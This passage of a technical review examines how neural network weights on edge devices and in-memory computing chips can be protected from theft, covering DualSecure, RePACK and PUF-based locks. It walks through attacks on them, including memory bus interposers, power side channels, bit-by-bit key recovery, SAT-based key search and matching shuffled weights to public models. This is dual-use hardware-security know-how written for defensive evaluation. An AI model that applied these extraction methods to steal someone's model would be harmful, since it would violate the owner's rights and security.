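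The chipmakers say they never promised to stop such attacks. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said that attacks with a physical interposer were outside the scope of its memory encryption, as its 2021 paper had already explained. It recommended its optional integrity codes as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. In a later notice, Intel (2025) said that TEE.fail did not change its position. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD likewise calls physical attacks out of scope and says it plans no mitigation.

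With the integrity codes on, De Meulemeester and colleagues could no longer use DDRop to tamper with other customers' protected machines, but they could still use it to forge the attestation of a machine they had started themselves.

The chipmakers' position is workable for servers, because data centre operators can lock their doors and check their staff. Intel also recommended choosing cloud providers with good physical security. These precautions don't help a device maker whose customers own the device.

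### From servers to edge devices

The low prices don't apply directly to edge devices. All four attacks were on servers, whose memory comes in removable modules, so an attacker can put an interposer between a module and its slot. Many edge devices have memory chips soldered to the board, and some have them stacked on top of the processor, with no slot and few or no exposed wires. Recording that traffic could take more skill and different equipment, and might damage the device. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that owners of everyday laptops and phones don't need to worry about DDRop.

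The attackers also controlled the server's operating system. Chuang and colleagues could record only one of at least 16 memory channels, so they changed the system to place the data they wanted on that channel and force the processor to fetch it from memory. A drone or camera that runs only software signed by its maker would make such changes much harder.

In other respects, an edge device is easier to attack. It may have only one or two memory channels, so a tap could miss much less of the traffic. If its accelerator reloads the weights for every picture, the attacker doesn't have to force the processor to fetch them. Most importantly, the server attacks had to get around encryption, which an edge device may not have.

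### Which edge chips encrypt their memory

Encryption support varies from chip to chip, and a product may not use the encryption its chip supports. The STM32N6, with its built-in cipher unit, is the clearest example of this support in the manufacturers' documents discussed so far, but the developer has to decide what to encrypt. Intel's technical paper describes encryption for server processors from the third generation of Xeon Scalable onwards, and Intel warns that not all its chips can protect every type of memory. NVIDIA's encrypted PCIe link is also a data-centre feature, so it isn't evidence about Jetson computers.

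Chip makers can also remove memory encryption after sale. Roach (2026), in *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs*, reports that a firmware update had quietly removed it from some of AMD's desktop processors and that, after complaints, AMD planned to restore it in July 2026. These aren't edge chips, but a camera maker who relies on a similar feature would have to check that it still works after every update.

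AMD is also adding protection against physical attacks to the back of its silicon, according to *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026). This should make the chip itself harder to attack, but a tap records signals outside the chip, so the maker would still need to encrypt the memory.

A camera or drone maker therefore has to check that the chip's encryption covers the accelerator's traffic as well as the main processor's, and that it is turned on. The computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones were reportedly unencrypted, which suggests that some builders don't take even the simpler step of encrypting stored files.

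### What the owner can still ask

Encrypting the memory doesn't stop the owner from using the device, so in the SEAL experiments the victim model still labelled the attacker's pictures when everything in memory was encrypted. A device that makes thirty inferences a second would take about 22 minutes to label the 40,000 extra pictures. But encryption forces the attacker to train a copy instead of recording an exact one, which matters most when good pictures are hard to find or the attacker needs the victim model's own weights.

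## DualSecure and RePACK: chips that compute correctly only with a key or their own circuitry

Encrypting off-chip memory works because the processor can decrypt each block of weights before using it. An in-memory computing chip calculates directly with the stored conductances, so it has no decryption step. Its array therefore holds the weights unencrypted, and if the memory is non-volatile, they remain there when the power is off. The chip's inputs and outputs also remain exposed.

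DualSecure (2020) and RePACK (2025) assume that an attacker may read the stored values, so they try to make those values useless without the owner's key or the circuitry of one particular chip.

### Why the array holds unencrypted weights

*New Security Challenges on Machine Learning Inference Engine* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2020), which proposed DualSecure, explains that a chip with encrypted weights would have to read them row by row, decrypt them at the edge of the array, and multiply them digitally. This would be slow, use more energy, and give up the analogue calculation that is the point of the design.

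Digital in-memory chips allow more ways to protect a model. *Digital in-memory compute for machine learning applications with input and model security* (Kochar, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chip that decrypts the model locally with a lightweight cipher and generates the key with its existing circuits. This protects the model on its way to the chip, though the chip presumably still needs usable weights while it computes.

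Huang and colleagues distinguish two attacks. In the first, the attacker reads the stored weights and programs them into another chip, which avoids the cost of training. The attacker can probe the analogue-to-digital converters (ADCs), which turn each column's current into a number, without touching the memory cells. Makers typically include precise ADCs to check every cell when they load the weights, and the same readings would reveal the weights to an attacker.

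The second attack replicates the model from input-output pairs. Huang and colleagues consider it easier to attempt, because few people can probe the inside of a chip, while anyone who has the chip can run it.

Some attackers may not need a probe to get the weights either. In *Extracting Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Through Power Analysis of Adder-Trees*, Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues recovered every weight of a digital in-memory design from its power consumption. They grouped the weights by how many binary ones each contained, then compared the groups with recordings of known weights. Their method analyses the digital circuits that add up the products, so it doesn't directly apply to an analogue array.

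### DualSecure: weights tuned to one chip's errors

DualSecure defends against copied weights by fitting the weights to manufacturing differences in each chip's ADCs. An ADC compares a column's current with a series of reference levels. Suppose a column adds up to 11, and the level that separates 10 from 11 should be 10.5. If all of this chip's levels are 1 too high, the ADC outputs 10. The maker can raise some weights until the column adds up to 12, which this chip outputs as 11. An accurate chip with the same weights would output 12.

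To make these corrections, the maker retrains the network for each chip. The chip processes the training pictures with its own faulty ADCs, and software calculates how to change the weights. Huang and colleagues needed one or two passes through 50,000 pictures. At thirty pictures a second, one pass would take about 28 minutes per chip, though a faster chip would take less time. They also point out that analogue chips need some individual retraining anyway.

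The errors must be large enough to spoil a copy but small enough to correct. The researchers therefore chose a type of ADC that uses one comparator repeatedly, so that its errors are all in the same direction. A 5-bit ADC of the other common type has 31 comparators, whose errors partly cancel out.

Simulations tested the defence on VGG-8, an eight-layer image classifier, using the CIFAR-10 images. The network's accuracy was about 92% in software and about 91% on the chip it was tuned for. On other chips, the same weights gave 40 to 70% accuracy.

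This defence stops only an attacker who copies the weights to another chip and leaves them unchanged. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker could still sell the network as software, although they expect it to perform worse away from its original chip. An attacker with enough labelled pictures could also repeat the maker's retraining on the new chip, since the method is public and took the maker only one or two passes through the training data.

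Park, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *Model‐Inversion‐Resistant Physical Unclonable Neural Network Using Vertical NAND Flash Memory*, go further by making a whole layer of the network specific to the chip. They give that layer random conductances that nobody can reproduce on another chip, and train the network with it in place. An attacker who copied the other layers would still lack the layer those were trained to work with.

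### DualSecure: a shuffle that only a key puts right

The defence against replication changes the order of a layer's channels, which are the separate feature maps it receives from the layer before. Take a layer with three input channels, A, B and C, whose values at one position are 4, 1 and 2. One filter has the weights 3, −1 and 2, so the correct result is 4 × 3 + 1 × (−1) + 2 × 2 = 15. The maker stores the three weights in a different order, and the key tells the chip which channel to send to each row:

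| Row | Stored weight | Input without the key | Input with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 (A) | 2 (C) |
| 2 | 3 | 1 (B) | 4 (A) |
| 3 | −1 | 2 (C) | 1 (B) |
| Result | | 9 | 15 |

The chip rearranges the inputs with a second array made of SRAM, a memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Each SRAM column contains a single 1, which selects the channel for one row of weights. The owner keeps the key on a server, and the device downloads it each time it starts, after proving its identity. A key that stores the order of 128 channels fits in 112 bytes.

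Three channels have only six possible orders, so Huang and colleagues leave the first layer, which reads red, green and blue, unshuffled. A layer with 128 channels has 128! orders, or about 4 × 10²¹⁵. An attacker doesn't need the exact order, because a key with half of the channels in the right place already restores too much accuracy. But guessing even that many is hopeless. The chance that a random order of *N* channels puts at least *n* in the right place is no more than

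[*N*! / (*n*! (*N* − *n*)!)] × (*N* − *n*)! / *N*! = 1 / *n*!

For 64 channels out of 128, this is about 8 × 10⁻⁹⁰. A layer with few channels can have extra rows of fake weights that always receive zero. Adding 16 such rows to a 32-channel layer raises the number of possible arrangements from about 3 × 10³⁵ to 6 × 10⁴⁷.

In the simulations, shuffling one layer of VGG-8 reduced the model's accuracy to below 20% for an attacker using a random key, compared with 10% for guessing.

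The shuffle uses an SRAM array that, with its circuits, takes up more space than the weight array it serves, even counting the weight array's ADCs. But the SRAM array is about a hundred times faster, so several weight arrays can share one. Shuffling every layer would still add about 50% to the area of a chip with 2-bit weights, so Huang and colleagues recommend shuffling only the two most significant bits of the weights in one early layer. Rahman and Burleson hide which row belongs to which input with less added circuitry. Their circuit swaps rows in groups of three and adds 2.34% more transistors to a 128 × 128 array. It allows about 2¹⁰⁹ keys, far fewer than a full shuffle but still too many to try.

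### RePACK: a secret that comes from the chip

DualSecure needs a server to supply the key. *PUFiM*, a related proposal, criticises earlier protections for in-memory chips for leaving the key unprotected and its origin unclear. One alternative is a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a chip-specific secret from random manufacturing differences, so the chip can regenerate the secret whenever it needs it.

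Yue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Physical unclonable in-memory computing for simultaneous protecting private data*, built such a PUF into RePACK, which is meant to hide a network's inputs, weights and structure. The PUF determines how the chip arranges its data through what they call a bipartite-sort coding scheme, which divides items into two groups. For example, if the PUF marks columns A, B, C and D with 0, 1, 1 and 0, the chip could store the columns marked 0 first, in the order A, D, B, C. Without the marks, nobody can tell each column's original position.

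There are six ways to mark two columns out of four. For a core with 128 columns, Yue and colleagues put the number of possibilities at 5.77 × 10⁷⁵. That matches the number of ways to pick 128 items out of 256, which would be consistent with sorting them into two equal groups. A brute-force search might need that many guesses, but the number doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who can test parts of a guess separately.

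RePACK has better hardware evidence than DualSecure, whose evidence is all simulated. Yue and colleagues implemented RePACK on a 40 nm chip with resistive memory. According to Peking University, where the work was done, the PUF still gave no errors in about 147,000 bits after 100 million readings. It also remained stable at different voltages and temperatures and after long baking. Stability matters because one wrong bit could send data to the wrong place and spoil the owner's results. The university says the protection adds no clock cycles and describes its hardware overhead as low.

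Protecting inputs matters if someone else's pictures pass through the chip, even when the attacker owns the camera. In *Practical Power Side-Channel Attack on Analog Compute-in-Memory Macro*, Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues (2026) recovered medical scans from the power consumption of a manufactured analogue chip. The chip processed one binary digit of each input value at a time and used more power when more of the digits were 1. They combined the eight readings for each position to estimate its brightness. The best reconstruction scored 0.71 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. They did not recover any weights.

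### A binarized network with flipped signs

*Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures* (Rajendran, Deb and Chattopadhyay, 2025) uses a PUF to lock a network whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Such networks need little energy, and flipping a sign takes very little circuitry.

For example, if a neuron has inputs +1, −1, −1, +1 and weights +1, −1, +1, +1, the products add up to 2, so with a threshold of zero it outputs +1. If the PUF key marks the first and last rows, the maker reverses the signs of those two weights and stores all four as −1, −1, +1, −1. With the key, the chip also reverses the first and last inputs, so the reversals cancel out and the sum is still 2. Without the key, the chip leaves the inputs unchanged, the sum becomes −2, and the neuron outputs −1.

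The scheme can also swap neighbouring rows or columns. Rajendran and colleagues tested three combinations of swaps and reversals on a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 96.74% with the key and between 7.7% and 13.3% without it, even when they protected only one layer. They reported that the scheme increased power use by less than 1%.

They describe the method as a very special case of fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data. The comparison is generous, because a nearly right key to a lock made of swaps and reversals gives a nearly working network, whereas a strong cipher would make that key as useless as any other wrong one. *SNNGX* (2024) found a similar weakness in its own lock for another type of network. In its most efficient version, which encrypted only 17 of a layer's 1,152 weights, five correct bits of the key were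 enough to restore 40% accuracy.

### An attacker with an unpowered chip

Someone who takes apart a switched-off DualSecure chip may be able to read the shuffled weights but should not find the key, since SRAM loses its data without power. However, a key that always occupied the same cells might leave a trace. Sorrentino and colleagues cite experiments in which data stored in SRAM for a long time aged the transistors unevenly, and the effect showed up when the memory was next switched on.

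In the PUF designs, the attacker finds rearranged weights and must either get the secret from the PUF or work without it. Rajendran and colleagues assume that the attacker can reverse-engineer the chip and read all its weights but can never learn what the PUF produces. This is a strong assumption because the secret has to reach the circuits that reverse the inputs, and an attacker able to probe an ADC might also be able to probe those circuits. RePACK's PUF is made of resistive memory cells, so methods for reading the weight cells might also work on it.

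#### Recovering the key bit by bit

An attacker can also work out the key from the weights. Basak, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network*, broke an earlier version of the binarized lock, which only swapped neighbouring columns. Each of the key's 256 bits determined whether one pair of columns changed places. The researchers tested one bit at a time, because trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys would be impossible. For each bit, they ran the network with the pair swapped and unswapped and kept whichever arrangement classified more pictures correctly, for a total of 512 tests.

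The attacker was assumed to have the stored weights, the layer structure and 5,000 labelled digits. In about seven minutes, the attack recovered 85% of the key and raised accuracy from 58% to 93.5%, compared with 96.5% for the original model. Testing eight bits together took about an hour and did only slightly better.

For comparison, Basak and colleagues trained a new binarized network on the same 5,000 digits, and it reached only 59%. The stolen weights were probably less valuable than this suggests, because ordinary classifiers reached about 90% with 900 digits in experiments by Yang and colleagues. An attacker with 5,000 labelled digits therefore hardly needs to steal a network that reads digits. The more important finding is that the attacker could check each part of the key separately, which would also matter for a network that is hard to train.

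The later scheme may resist this attack better. Swapping columns alone left accuracy above 50%, so each correct bit made a visible difference. With reversals added, accuracy starts at about 10%, and one correct bit among hundreds of wrong ones may make no measurable difference. DualSecure's shuffle has a similar advantage, because a random order puts only one channel in the right place on average, while a random binary key has about half its bits right. But Rajendran and colleagues measured only how badly the network performs without the key, and did not test any method of finding it. An attacker might, for example, be able to spot reversed rows in the first layer, where each row belongs to one pixel and neighbouring pixels often have similar weights.

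#### Comparing the weights with a public model

Many makers start from a public network and adjust it to their task, so an attacker can compare the shuffled weights with the public ones. If the public version of the three-channel filter has weights of 2.9, −1.2 and 1.8, and the chip stores 2, 3 and −1, the original order is clearly 3, −1, 2.

Researchers have done this with language models whose makers shuffle the weights in software. According to *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026), an attack called ArrowMatch undoes shuffling and rescaling by matching the weight columns with those of a public model. ArrowCloak, a defense designed in response, adds a further mask to the weights. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) then removed the mask and recovered the order without querying the victim model or using its training data. These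 attacks have not been tried on memristor chips, where reading errors would add noise to the weights, but a shuffle like DualSecure's gives little protection to a network that closely resembles a public one.

### An attacker with a device that is already unlocked

All three designs are meant to let an authorised device compute correctly, so anyone who has one can collect correct input-output pairs and run a replication attack as if there were no lock. Huang and colleagues accept that this threat exists as long as the chip answers correctly, and deal with it by treating only unauthorised users as attackers. This leaves a camera's buyer free to copy the model, as with the decaying chips.

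The designs differ in how long a device stays unlocked. A DualSecure drone loses its key when it loses power, so it needs a network connection to receive another each time it starts, though not while it flies. The owner can refuse to send a new key to a captured drone, but the drone may keep answering queries if the captor keeps the battery connected.

A device with a PUF unlocks itself, so someone who captures a drone protected by RePACK or the binarized lock could switch it on and collect answers indefinitely, unless the maker added a separate password or login. The PUF prevents the weights from working on a different chip, but it doesn't distinguish the owner from anyone else who has the device. A chip whose answers become less accurate with use limits how many good input-answer pairs a captor can collect.

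#### Using correct answers to find the key

An unlocked device also makes it much easier to find the key. *Designing with Deception* (2025) describes the standard attack on locked circuits, the SAT attack, which uses software that solves logical constraints. The software looks for an input that would produce different outputs under two possible keys. The attacker tries that input on an unlocked chip, discards every key that would have produced a different output from the chip's, and repeats this until only the correct key is left.

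In the three-channel layer, an attacker who has read the stored weights 2, 3 and −1 and can see the layer's output needs only two inputs to find the order. When they set channel A to 1 and the others to 0, the unlocked chip outputs 3, so A must go to the second row. That leaves two of the six possible orders. Setting only B to 1 gives −1, so B goes to the third row and C to the first. With 128 channels, there are about 4 × 10²¹⁵ possible orders, but 127 such inputs would be enough if every weight were different. The search is harder in practice because a real attacker may not be able to set the channels directly or see the layer's output, and many weights will be equal.

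The SAT attack has still worked on many designs. Sorrentino and colleagues describe CiMSAT, a version adapted to the small errors of analogue in-memory chips. Its developers tested it on 176 configurations of 14 ways to disguise the contents of such chips. It undid 90% of them within 1,000 seconds and 98% within about a day, and the recovered networks classified digits and CIFAR-10 pictures with high accuracy. The developers didn't test manufactured chips, and the survey gives only totals, so the results don't show how DualSecure or RePACK would fare. *A Lightweight PUF-Based Weights Obfuscation Technique for Secure In-Memory AI Inference* (2025) reports a design that withstood every attack its developers tried and needed less than 3% extra area. Given CiMSAT's results, developers ought to include a SAT attack in their tests.

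An attacker could open one camera to read its weights and get correct outputs from another camera of the same model. Both cameras run the same network, even if their PUFs arrange the weights differently.

### An attacker who trains on a locked chip's answers

A locked chip still gives answers, but most are wrong. With a random key, the shuffled VGG-8 was right less than 20% of the time, and the binarized network rarely did better than guessing. A copy trained on those answers would imitate the broken network, and collecting more input-output pairs wouldn't help because the chip makes the same mistakes every time. The locks therefore work as intended against this attacker, who has no labels and cannot see inside the chip.

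The attacker is more likely to succeed if they can read the locked weights and have some correctly labelled pictures. They can then train the network, starting from those weights, until it works again, without finding the key. *Deep-Lock* (2020) reports that this worked fairly well against HPNN, an earlier key-based lock. The retrained networks reached 82.43% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and 78.53% on CIFAR-10.

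It isn't clear how much the locked weights contributed to the retrained network's accuracy. In the SEAL experiments, copies reached about 75% on CIFAR-10 without any of the victim's weights, although the networks and training pictures were different. If the two results are roughly comparable, most of that accuracy came from the attacker's own labelled pictures, and the lock hid most of what was worth stealing.
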